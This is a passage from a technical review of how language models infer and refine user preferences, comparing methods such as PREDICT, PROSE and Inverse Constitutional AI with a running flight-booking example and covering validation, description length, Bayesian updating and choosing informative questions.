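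Greater capability may widen the gap between prediction and choice. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' judgements of games with people's judgements and with estimates from game theory. OpenAI's GPT-5 was closer to the game-theoretic answers, and further from the human ones, than the earlier o3 was. Weaker models that answered without reasoning were far from the game-theoretic answers, so not all language models have this problem. The study measured how models judge games, which may differ from how they explain another person's choices.

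The wording of a refinement prompt can reinforce the assumption that a choice reflects the user's preferences. PREDICT's prompt for writing tasks states that an underlying set of preferences explains why the user writes as they do, and it lets the model leave the set unchanged only when the two texts don't clearly differ. That is reasonable for an email, which takes many deliberate decisions to write. Booking a flight takes one click, so a flight assistant's prompt should also let the model answer that the choice may have been a mistake and keep the set unchanged until a similar surprise occurs.

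## Checking each preference and keeping the set small

Refinement tends to lengthen a preference set, because the model has reason to add a preference whenever the user does something the existing ones don't explain. PREDICT and PROSE therefore split the refined set into components that each make one claim, and test each component against other things the user has done.

### Splitting compound statements

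In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, a language model splits the preference "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" into "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis".

Splitting a preference statement into components makes errors easier to isolate. Suppose an assistant has inferred "prefers nonstop flights that leave after nine", and the user then books a flight that leaves after nine but has a stop. An assistant that tests the statement as a whole has to either keep the wrong claim about nonstop flights or discard the correct one about departure time. Components also let the inferring model change one claim without rewriting the rest. They can be combined in any way, so three components that can each be present or absent describe eight different users.

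The evidence for splitting compound preferences is mixed. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared PREDICT with a version that kept them whole. On their −2 to +2 rating of the assistant's writing, summaries averaged 0.78 with splitting and 0.81 without, and emails averaged 1.10 with splitting and 1.09 without. Results varied less between runs with splitting. The standard deviation was 0.06 instead of 0.13 for summaries and 0.10 instead of 0.28 for emails. The researchers suggest that a compound preference can express something richer, but that an error in one is harder to find and repair.

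The split preferences were also closer in wording to the true ones, according to an automatic measure of text similarity. This is weaker evidence, because the true preferences in this test were also lists of short components.

### Scoring each component

To validate a component, PREDICT shows a language model the component and one of the user's past examples. The model picks one of five answers, from "strongly confirms the preference" (+2) through neutral (0) to "strongly contradicts the preference" (−2). PREDICT repeats this for up to five related examples, averages the scores, and drops the component if the average is below 0.25. It must score at least two examples before dropping a component, so a single odd answer from the model can't remove a correct preference. In the grid world, where the written record is more ambiguous, it must score at least three.

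Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose PROSE's threshold separately for each model. After trying several values with each, they settled on 0.25 for a small Qwen model, 0.5 for two versions of GPT-4o and 0.75 for a larger Qwen model. Models probably differ in how readily they answer "confirms".

A model might score four components on the flight choices like this:

| Component | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Mean | Result |
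|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers nonstop flights" | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −0.75 | Dropped |
| "Avoids early departures" | +2 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | Kept |
| "Likes late-morning flights" | +2 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | Kept |
| "Prefers the cheaper flight" | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | Dropped |

In choice 1 the user took a nonstop flight, but it also left later, so the choice only mildly supports "prefers nonstop flights." The user then paid $60 more for a flight with a stop in choice 2 and accepted a stop to save $60 in choice 3. Both flights in choice 4 were nonstop, so it gives no evidence either way. The score of +1 for choice 1 is a little low, since that choice fits "avoids early departures" no better than it fits this preference, but raising it to +2 would only lift the mean to −0.5.

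Choices 1 and 2 strongly support "avoids early departures", since the user paid $60 more to leave at ten or eleven instead of six. Choice 3 gives no evidence either way because neither flight left early. In choice 4 the user took the 06:30 flight, but the alternative cost $250 more, so the contradiction is mild.

"Likes late-morning flights" gets the same scores and also stays. Validation tests each component separately, so it can't remove duplicates. PREDICT uses another prompt to have the model combine overlapping preferences while keeping each one's distinct intent and, where possible, its exact wording. These two components overlap but aren't identical, because a 15:00 flight satisfies only "avoids early departures". Keeping "avoids early departures" is safer because it doesn't imply a preference between 10:00 and 15:00, and the record contains no afternoon flights from which to infer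 one.

The last row shows a drawback of splitting preferences. The set from the previous section read "avoids early departures, otherwise prefers the cheaper flight", where "otherwise" gave the first preference priority. Once the two are separate components, the user's willingness to pay $60 for a later start counts as evidence that they don't care about price at all. The assistant drops "prefers the cheaper flight" and can no longer predict choice 3. If the model had scored the first two choices as mild contradictions, the mean would have been 0.5 and the component would have stayed. Whether it stays therefore depends on whether the model takes into account the other differences between the flights.

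### What validation adds

Validation improved PREDICT on all three tasks. On the 0-to-100 scale from the refinement experiments, the gains were 7.0 points in the grid world, 5.2 for emails and 1.6 for summaries. (The paper's text reverses the last two figures, but its table of scores implies this order.) None of the gains is much larger than the variation between runs. PROSE gained 1.7 points on its writing tasks.

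Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues looked through PROSE's logs to find out why the effect was so small. Validation removed components that were irrelevant, such as "be concise and direct", or that fitted only one text, such as "include personal details about characters". But removing them hardly changed the writing, because the irrelevant ones mostly described what the model would have done anyway, and the model ignored the overly specific ones when they didn't apply. A false preference is likely to do more harm in a task like booking, where it can rule out the flight the user wants. Validation may have helped most in the grid world because the planner there acts on every statement literally, including false ones.

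Validation usually shortened the descriptions as well. With the larger Qwen model, the average description for summaries fell from 937 characters to 628. With GPT-4o it fell from 490 to 447, though descriptions for emails grew from 514 to 532. Even after validation, the descriptions were roughly four to seven times as long as the true preferences, which took about 120 characters.

The check sometimes removes a preference that is nearly right. One user liked rhetorical questions, and PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". The user's texts contained many of them, so the check removed the whole component. Splitting the component would not help, because "sparingly" is not a preference by itself.

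Another weakness is that the prompt for writing tasks shows the model only what the user wrote. The preference "Highlight internal conflict" misdescribed one user's style, but it matched the content of many of the forum posts that user was summarising. A check on flight preferences can avoid this problem by including the flight the user turned down. If both flights have a feature, choosing one of them isn't evidence that the user likes that feature.

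### Coverage and accuracy

Averaging over all past choices can also remove a correct preference that nothing contradicts, because irrelevant choices lower the mean. Suppose the component is "avoids overnight flights", and only one of five past bookings included an overnight option. The user chose a daytime flight instead, but it was also slightly cheaper, so the booking is a mild confirmation and scores 1. The other four bookings are neutral and score 0. The mean is 1/5 = 0.2, so the component is removed. A strong confirmation, which scores 2, would have saved it by raising the mean to 0.4. But if the assistant had checked nine bookings, even a strong confirmation would not have been enough, since 2/9 is about 0.22.

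The average conflates how often a statement applies with how often it is right. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* measures the two separately, as coverage and accuracy. A language model applies the statement to each pair of options and votes for one or answers "not applicable". Coverage is the share of pairs that receive a vote, and accuracy is the share of those votes that match the person's choice.

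On the four flight choices, "avoids early departures" has a coverage of 75% and an accuracy of 67%. "Prefers nonstop flights" has the same coverage but an accuracy of 33%. On the five bookings in the overnight example, "avoids overnight flights" has a coverage of 20% and an accuracy of 100%, so the assistant has little evidence for it and none against it.

A statement with high coverage can still be useless. *PReMISE* (2026), which selects written criteria for judging AI responses, drops criteria that apply often but predict no better than chance. For example, length may differ in many pairs of responses while the longer one wins only about half the time. A real preference can score just as badly if a stronger one often outweighs it. On the flight choices, "prefers the cheaper flight" has a coverage of 100% but an accuracy of 50%, because a stronger preference outweighed it in choices 1 and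 2. To tell indifference from a preference that is often outweighed, the assistant can look at choices where the stronger preference doesn't apply. Here that leaves only choice 3, in which the user took the cheaper flight.

High accuracy can mislead when coverage is low. In one experiment in *Open Problems*, the researchers selected 30 statements using 520 comparisons of AI responses. Median accuracy on those comparisons was 100%, but median coverage was only 0.4%, or about two comparisons. On new comparisons, median accuracy was about 60%. A statement that has been right twice may have been right by chance, and a search through enough candidates will find many such statements.

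Most methods therefore require a minimum amount of evidence. *Inverse Constitutional AI* drops statements that apply to less than 10% of the data. ICAI+, which also rewrites statements based on their failures, sets the minimum at 2% to 4% and usually applies it only after 50 comparisons. It checks a statement's accuracy only after the statement has applied more than four times. *CLEAR* (2026), a recommendation system that describes users' interests in words, counts the events in a person's history that support each inferred interest and drops interests with too few.

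*CLEAR* exempts interests that the user has declared. Someone who has just told the assistant that they never fly overnight shouldn't need to prove it with past bookings. An assistant could mark inferred preferences that have little evidence as provisional instead of deleting them, so that a single relevant booking would be enough to decide whether to keep one.

### Why a short set predicts better

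Some statements fit a record by chance. If the user ignores a feature that differs between the options in all four flight choices, a statement in favour of it has a one in 16 chance of matching every choice. Out of 32 such statements, about two would be expected to match, even though they wouldn't help predict the user's later choices. Keeping the set small limits how many of these statements it includes.

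A short set is also easier to read and correct. A user can look over five sentences before booking, but is unlikely to look over fifty. Duplicates can keep a correction from working. If the user deletes "avoids early departures" but "likes late-morning flights" is further down the list, the assistant will keep picking the same flights, and the user will wonder why.

The minimum description length principle turns the trade-off between fit and size into a calculation. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

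L(H) + L(D | H).

Here the hypothesis H is the preference set, and the data D are the user's choices. L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the set, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the choices given the set. A good set predicts most of the choices, so they take few bits to describe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a longer hypothesis has to shorten the description of the data by more bits than it adds.

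Suppose the set's predictions are wrong 10% of the time. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event with probability p, so a choice that matches the prediction takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and one that contradicts it takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. Correcting one wrong prediction saves the difference, about 3.2 bits. If a new statement takes 20 bits to describe, it must correct at least seven predictions to be worth adding, because correcting six saves only 19 bits and correcting seven saves 22. Predictions the statement spoils are subtracted from this count, so one that fixes nine and spoils two has corrected seven.

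The more predictable a statement is, the fewer bits it takes. Twenty bits are enough to pick one statement from about a million equally likely ones. A language model can supply more realistic probabilities, with some preferences much more likely than others. A statement with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits and needs to correct only four predictions to be worth keeping. A preference for even flight numbers is much less likely, so a user would have to show it many more times.

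This is Bayes' rule in another form, with a prior of 2 to the power −L(H). In the flight example, adding a price limit to "avoids early departures" corrects only the prediction for choice 4. The limit is worth adding if it takes less than 3.2 bits, which means its probability must be above one in nine. The comparison between a price limit and a slip in the previous section gave the same figure.

The result of the calculation depends on how someone assigns lengths to statements, and there is no uniquely correct way to do that. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. "Needs wheelchair assistance" might never correct seven predictions, but an assistant that dropped it to save 20 bits would be making a serious mistake.

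### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

*Inverse Constitutional AI* sets a simpler limit, on the number of statements. It borrows its name from constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts with the feedback and looks for the principles. If p₀ is the set of original choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes when it follows constitution c, the objective is to

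maximise agreement(p₀, p_M(c)) over c, with at most n principles in c.

Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same. The method has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair of texts and the preferred one, and proposes several principles that would explain the preference. By default it does this with two different prompts, to get a wider range.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups them.
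3. **Deduplicate.** The method picks one principle at random from each cluster.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first text, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The method drops principles that do more harm than good or that rarely apply. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

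The ranking in step 5 rewards both coverage and accuracy. In 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI responses, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right on 57.1% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 45.5% of pairs and was right on 62.3% of those. For every 100 pairs, the first has about 14 more correct votes than incorrect ones and the second about 11, so the less accurate principle ranks higher.

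The researchers tested the method on three artificial sets of 30 choices. One followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. Another followed rules that language models already favour, such as preferring truthful answers, and the third reversed those rules. They also tested it on human judgements, all reversed, from AlpacaEval, a collection of comparisons between AI responses. The table shows how many choices a language model predicted correctly without any principles, with the full method, and with two reduced versions of it.

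| Choices | No principles | Full method | No testing or filtering | No deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rules | 37.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% | 80.0% |
| Rules the model favours | 100.0% | 92.2% | 69.4% | 93.9% |
| Rules the model opposes | 0.0% | 84.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| Reversed human judgements | 26.9% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 70.0% |

Testing and filtering matter far more here than validation did in PREDICT. One likely reason is that each principle comes from a single pair and has not been refined, so many candidates are poor. Without testing, a random selection of candidates goes into the constitution.

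Removing duplicate principles made little consistent difference. The researchers suggest that repeating a principle can help when it goes against a model's own tendencies, as the reversed judgements do. A duplicate also gives a preference more weight in a majority vote. If the set contains both "avoids early departures" and "likes late-morning flights", they outvote "prefers the cheaper flight", which is the right result in choices 1 and 2 but the wrong one in choice 4. An assistant that removes duplicates may therefore need another way to record how strong a preference is.

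The artificial choices based on arbitrary rules also show the effect of n, the limit on the number of principles. Although three rules produced the choices, a limit of five worked better than a limit of three, and raising it further helped little. With only three principles, each has to match a different rule to cover all three rules, so two extra principles allow for a miss.

The results for individuals are encouraging but slight. The researchers wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 12 and 9 choices. The first user's constitution predicted 93.1% of their choices, up from 83.3% without one, and the second user's predicted 94.4%, up from 88.9%. Averaged over six runs, the gain is about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second. The researchers held out no choices for testing, so the figures measure how well the principles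 describe the recorded choices rather than how well they would predict new ones.

### Choosing statements that complement each other

Ranking statements one at a time tends to fill a list with near-copies, because a statement that resembles the best one will score almost as well. *Open Problems* instead built the list greedily. It started with an empty list and, at each step, added the candidate that let a majority vote of the list's statements get the most training choices right, stopping at 30 statements. This method favors statements that are right where the current list is wrong, even if their own accuracy is modest, over near-copies, which add little.

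The greedy lists were more varied but predicted held-out choices no better. With statements from the original method, a majority vote got 70.5% of the training choices right using the greedy list and 66.8% using the list ranked by correct minus incorrect votes. On held-out choices, it got 61.5% right with the greedy list and 62.7% with the ranked list. Greedy selection had partly overfitted the training choices, and it would probably overfit more with one person's few dozen bookings. It is still useful when people will read the list, because they learn more from 30 different statements than from the same five in several versions.

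Other methods measure similarity directly. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) merges similar criteria as it collects them, on the expectation that a fairly small, recurring vocabulary explains most judgements of AI responses. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) scores a set by how varied its statements are in meaning. The score penalises overlap, so adding another statement can lower it, which indicates when the set is complete.

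*CLEAR* checks whether two preference statements are redundant for a particular user by comparing the events that support them, because similar wording is an imperfect guide. If the same activity supports both statements, one may be redundant, even if their wording differs. For example, "prefers nonstop flights" and "prefers large airports" could be duplicates for someone whose nonstop flights have all left from a large airport. They would stop being duplicates if a small airport offered a nonstop flight, so an assistant should keep a note of the statement it removed.

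It is uncertain how much these steps improve prediction. ICAI+ produced statements that applied more often and were somewhat more accurate than the original method's, but a language model deciding from the full list gained only the one percentage point reported in the previous section. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* concludes that once statements reach a basic standard, their coverage and accuracy are poor guides to how well the whole list performs. An accurate statement may repeat or conflict with another, and a capable executor can make up for a vague list with its own judgement.

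The same experiments suggest a rough limit on the number of statements. Majority votes improved very little beyond 20 to 30 statements, and on Chatbot Arena they got worse because weaker statements began to outvote better ones. Those lists described many people's judgements on all kinds of topics, so a list of one person's flight preferences should need far fewer statements.

### When shortening loses exceptions

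The exceptions in ICAI+'s statements can be worth keeping even though they add length. One statement favours responses that follow numerical limits precisely, unless this introduces factual errors or leaves out something essential. Without the exception, the statement would be shorter and easier to read, but it would also favour responses that meet a limit by getting facts wrong or omitting something essential.

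Merging carries the same risk. A model asked to condense "avoids early departures" and "accepts early departures on work trips" might write "prefers convenient departure times", which no longer helps with either kind of trip. CIPHER lost the detail "second-person" in the same way. PREDICT's prompt for removing duplicates tells the model to preserve the original level of detail, but the model may still drop details. It is safer to test the merged statement on the choices that the original statements explained, and to accept it only if it predicts those choices as well as they did.

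The order of the components can also affect performance. While developing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at first sorted the components by length before condensing them. Performance was 11% lower on average than when they kept the model's original order.

An assistant can use description length to decide which exceptions to keep. Suppose a user avoids early departures except on work trips, and the exception takes ten bits to describe. At a 10% error rate, it must correct at least four predictions to justify its length. If the user flies for work every week, that will take about a month. If they fly for work once a year, the assistant should leave the exception out of the main list and store it with the booking that suggested it, so that it is available for the next work trip.

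## Tracking uncertainty and choosing what to ask next

Most of the methods described so far keep one preference set and attach no probabilities to it. After flight choice 4, an assistant using one of these methods has to record either "avoids early departures unless they save more than $100" or "avoids departures before 06:30", although both fit all four bookings. Suppose it records the first because it finds that one slightly more likely. If the next trip offers a $170 flight at 06:00 and a $420 flight at 10:00, it will book the 06:00 flight, and its records won't show that the user may well have wanted the other one.

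A posterior would keep that information. The assistant could store both versions of the set, at 60% and 40% for example, and apply Bayes' rule after each booking, as in the earlier table of three hypotheses. When a booking contradicts the leading version, probability shifts to the other stored version, so the inferring model doesn't have to generate an alternative from scratch. The 40% is also a sign that booking without asking is risky. Keeping several sets takes more computation, because the executor has to predict each choice under every one.

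A language model might also do this implicitly, by reading the past choices and weighing the explanations without writing down probabilities. Several groups have tested how well this works.

### Five rounds of flight bookings

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adapts the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight was the right choice. For each feature, the user prefers high or low values, strongly or weakly, or has no preference, which gives 624 possible users. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers.

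An ideal "Bayesian Assistant" served as the benchmark for the models. It starts with all 624 profiles equally likely and updates their probabilities after each round, according to whether each profile is compatible with the user's choice. With so few profiles, it can calculate the probabilities exactly, so its accuracy is the best anyone could expect from the same evidence.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
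|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would score 33%. Most of the models learned little after the first round, and the best of them needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Neither extending the game to 30 rounds, nor prompting the models to reason step by step, nor describing the flights purely in numbers helped much. The people, who played the assistant for 48 of the 624 users, improved more than most of the models but also fell far short of the ideal.

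Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on recorded games, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant in the recordings always recommended the right flight. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the last round, including on two tasks the models had not trained on.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
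|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Right answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Right answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Models learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even when those are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model can't infer it from the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the model also has, so copying it teaches the model how much to update its estimate of the user's preferences after each choice. The gains on hotels and shopping suggest that the models learned something more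 general than facts about flights. The shopping result is more useful in practice, because an exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to build for real products with free-form descriptions.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well with them from the start but didn't improve, probably because many people want the same things, such as a lower fare, and a model can guess that without seeing any of their choices. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve from round to round, and they ended up more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant. Its strict update assumes that users always choose in line with their preferences, and the participants often didn't. A lapse rate like the one Abels and colleagues used would probably have made the update less sensitive to inconsistent choices.

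### What the trained models represent

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly the Gemma versions. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model, as expected under Bayes' rule.

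The answer-trained model's mistakes were also less sensible than the Bayes-trained model's. When the Bayes-trained model missed the ideal recommendation, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice. The answer-trained model gave them 48% and 26%.

The researchers looked for beliefs inside the models using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. From about layer 15 of 42 onwards, the probes could recover the probability that the Bayesian Assistant would assign to each preference. They were more accurate for the Bayes-trained model than for the other model.

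A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They took the typical internal state for a given preference, such as one for low prices, and blended it into the model's own state as it ran. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied a different choice and stayed the same otherwise. Weighting both kinds of case equally, the Bayes-trained model passed 77% of the time and the answer-trained model 52%, close to chance. A random disturbance of the same size had almost no effect.

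Another experiment calculated the best flight directly from the decoded beliefs, bypassing the rest of the model. This raised agreement with the ideal from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the answer-trained model. The answer-trained model had therefore inferred more about the user than its recommendations showed. The Bayes-trained model was already using nearly everything the probes could find, so its remaining errors seem to come mostly from imperfect beliefs.

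Tsvilodub and colleagues do not call the result genuine Bayesian reasoning. They had to intervene on many words and eight layers at once to get any effect, which suggests that the beliefs are spread widely through the network. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when they restricted the model to passing a running summary from round to round, but only to 68% when they let it gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. The model seems to reread the whole record each time, so an assistant built this way has no stored posterior that someone could inspect and correct.

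### Larger and newer models

The models in those experiments are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of size using seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of its tasks is close to preference inference. The model reads descriptions of four types of film viewer, sees 50 ratings from an unknown viewer one at a time, and has to identify the viewer's type and predict how they would rate another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with meaningless labels so that general knowledge about films would not help.

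They scored each answer by its distance from the exact Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. For the viewer's type, the distance fell from 61 for the smallest models to 45 for the largest. For the predicted rating, it rose from 28 for the smallest Llama model to 53 for the largest. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the exact calculation used the full distributions, but that doesn't explain why the larger models did worse on ratings. Telling a model which type it had inferred helped in some cases, much as writing down a preference before planning helped in the household tasks described earlier.

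Larger models also tended to update too far. In a simpler task, the models watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted each next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1) / (n + 2), so three heads in four flips give 4/6, or 67%. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while large models' predictions were frequently too close to 0 or 100%. A booking assistant that made the same mistake as the large models would see a user choose three morning flights out of four and conclude that they almost always want morning flights.

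*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on investment choices. A simulated investor divides a budget between two assets, each of which pays out in a different one of two equally likely events. Two numbers describe the investor. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses value to them, and disappointment aversion measures how much additional weight they give the worse outcome. Each model receives 1, 5, 25 or 125 past choices and recommends how to divide the budget in 25 new cases.

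For one typical investor, GPT-5 came within 5% of the best allocation after only five choices. It was no closer after 125, and it also failed to improve with more choices for most other investors. GPT-5 learned risk aversion reasonably well, but its recommendations for the typical investor implied a disappointment aversion of about zero, the value in standard economic theory, however many choices it saw. Claude learned both traits across most of the range, and Gemini improved mainly for strongly disappointment-averse investors. Three ordinary statistical learning methods kept improving from 5 to 125 choices for every kind of investor, so the choices contained information that GPT-5 failed to extract.

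Updating is harder still when the preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on long histories in which some of the user's preferences changed. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would get 20%. To make the questions hard, the benchmark kept only those that five other models had got wrong without the history. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

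The most encouraging results come from models that reason at length before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first tests whether models' stated probabilities are consistent. If a model gives "the user has a price limit" a probability of 0.6 and a rival explanation 0.5, and only one of them can be true, someone could sell it a bet on each for $1.10 in total. Each bet pays $1 if correct, so the model would lose at least ten cents whatever happened. The paper then has models classify invented proteins from a series of experiments, with invented names and randomised probabilities so that nothing in the training data could help. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern models that reasoned first computed the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also write and run code,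 they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

The arithmetic of updating is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a current model. The invented proteins came with a fixed list of classes and defined probabilities for every experimental result, but an assistant working from a user's bookings has to think of the right hypotheses itself and judge how likely each choice would be under each one. The BayesBench ratings and GPT-5's investors show that models can get this wrong even when the evidence is plentiful.

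### Leaving the updating to explicit probability

In another approach, the language model provides information about people and a short program applies Bayes' rule. Qiu and colleagues tried a simple version in which the simulated user asked the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They then computed the recommendation from the model's answers. This generally worked better than asking the model to recommend a flight directly.

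Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use the language model only at the very beginning, before the user has chosen anything. A model can't sensibly say what weight someone puts on a minute of travel, because such weights have no natural unit. It can estimate how much they would pay to save an hour. The method converts each answer a into a weight β:

β = δ × c × a / u.

Here u converts the units, and c is the value assigned to one unit of money. The sign δ is −1 for things people pay to reduce, such as travel time, and +1 for things they pay to get. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay $30 to save an hour. With c set to 1 and u to 60 minutes, each minute of travel has a weight of −0.5 and each dollar of fare a weight of −1. A flight that takes two hours longer must then be $60 cheaper to be equally attractive.

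These weights are rescaled and become the centre of a bell-shaped prior, which the program updates with the exponential choice model each time the user chooses. The researchers tested this using Qwen3-32B as the language model on seven sets of real choices, including trips across London, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people from each.

Before the first choice, the method was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformative prior. It was also up to 18 points more accurate than having the same language model predict the choice directly, with the largest gap on the London trips (61.9% versus 44.1%). As choices accumulated, direct prediction fell further behind on four datasets and was never significantly better on any dataset.

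The advantage of the language model's prior over the empty prior shrank quickly, and on three datasets a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. A prior fitted to other people's choices on the same task usually did better than the language model's. Judged by how much probability it gave to the choices people made, the language model's prior was as useful as a survey of about 6 to 40 people. On most datasets it was almost as useful when the model knew nothing about the individual. The model mostly contributed knowledge of what people in general want from a car or a train, which is a reasonable starting point but provides little information about a particular user.

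The model was also overconfident in these experiments when asked how sure it was. The researchers had it give a plausible range for each quantity, but had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the prior would update at a normal speed. Asking eight times and using the spread of the answers also gave a prior that was far too narrow, because repeated answers vary due to randomness in text generation rather than doubt about the user. The researchers therefore ignored the model's stated uncertainty and used one fixed width throughout. An assistant that stores "avoids early departures (95% sure)" because the inferring model wrote 95% may be relying on a similarly overconfident estimate.

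Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine choices with what the user says. A driver might explain that they are taking the family out for the weekend, want a safe and scenic route and are in no hurry. With ω for the weights on features such as safety and speed, the posterior is

P(ω | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | ω) × P(ω | words).

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the first factor. For the second, the language model reads the driver's words and proposes several sets of weights, and the method gives higher probability to weights close to those proposals. In simulated route planning, MAPLE predicted 85% to 88% of new comparisons after five answers, depending on the language model. B-REX, a similar method that learns only from comparisons, reached 79% and came close to MAPLE with many more answers. The driver's words mostly determined the features' relative importance, and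 further comparisons hardly changed it.

A bad prior can do harm, though. In a second task, with a household robot, GPT-4o-mini badly misread some of the instructions, and the robot's plans were much worse than those B-REX produced without using language.

Both of these methods assign probabilities to numerical weights. The same division of labour works for preferences written as sentences if the inferring model proposes several complete sets of preferences, the executor estimates how likely each choice would be under each set, and a program multiplies the estimates. The sets stay readable and the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but the posterior is only as good as the executor's estimates.

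### Which question to ask

With a posterior, an assistant can also work out what it would learn from a question before asking it. The usual measure is expected information gain, which the flight-shopping assistant of Mindermann and colleagues used and which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. In the form that Filbry and colleagues give, the expected gain from a question q with answer y is

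EIG(q) = H[p(y | q)] − average over hypotheses θ of H[p(y | q, θ)].

The first term is how unsure the assistant is about the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew which hypothesis was true, and this part of the uncertainty is only noise.

The flight example has two rival revisions, a price limit and a later cut-off for "early". Suppose they are equally likely and the user's answer fits the true one 90% of the time. The assistant could ask the user to choose between a $170 flight at 06:00 and a $420 flight at 10:00. The revisions predict opposite answers, so each answer has a probability of 50% and the first term is 1 bit. Under either revision the answer is 90% predictable, which leaves 0.47 bits of noise. The expected information from the question is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the answer will move the odds from even to nine to one in favour of the revision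 it fits.

| Question | Price limit | Later cut-off | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 at 06:00 or $420 at 10:00 | 06:00 | 10:00 | 0.53 bits |
| $170 at 06:30 or $200 at 10:00 | 10:00 | 06:30 | 0.53 bits |
| $170 at 06:00 or $200 at 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 bits |

The last question gives no information because both hypotheses predict the same answer, so all the remaining uncertainty is noise. The first two are tied until the assistant also considers that choice 4 may have been a slip. If it was, the user should take the 10:00 flight in both. With probabilities of 50% for the price limit, 30% for the cut-off and 20% for a slip, the first question still gives 0.53 bits, but the second gives only 0.46 because it divides the hypotheses less evenly. Asking another question of the same kind would add less information, about 0.21 bits once the odds between the two revisions are nine to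 one.

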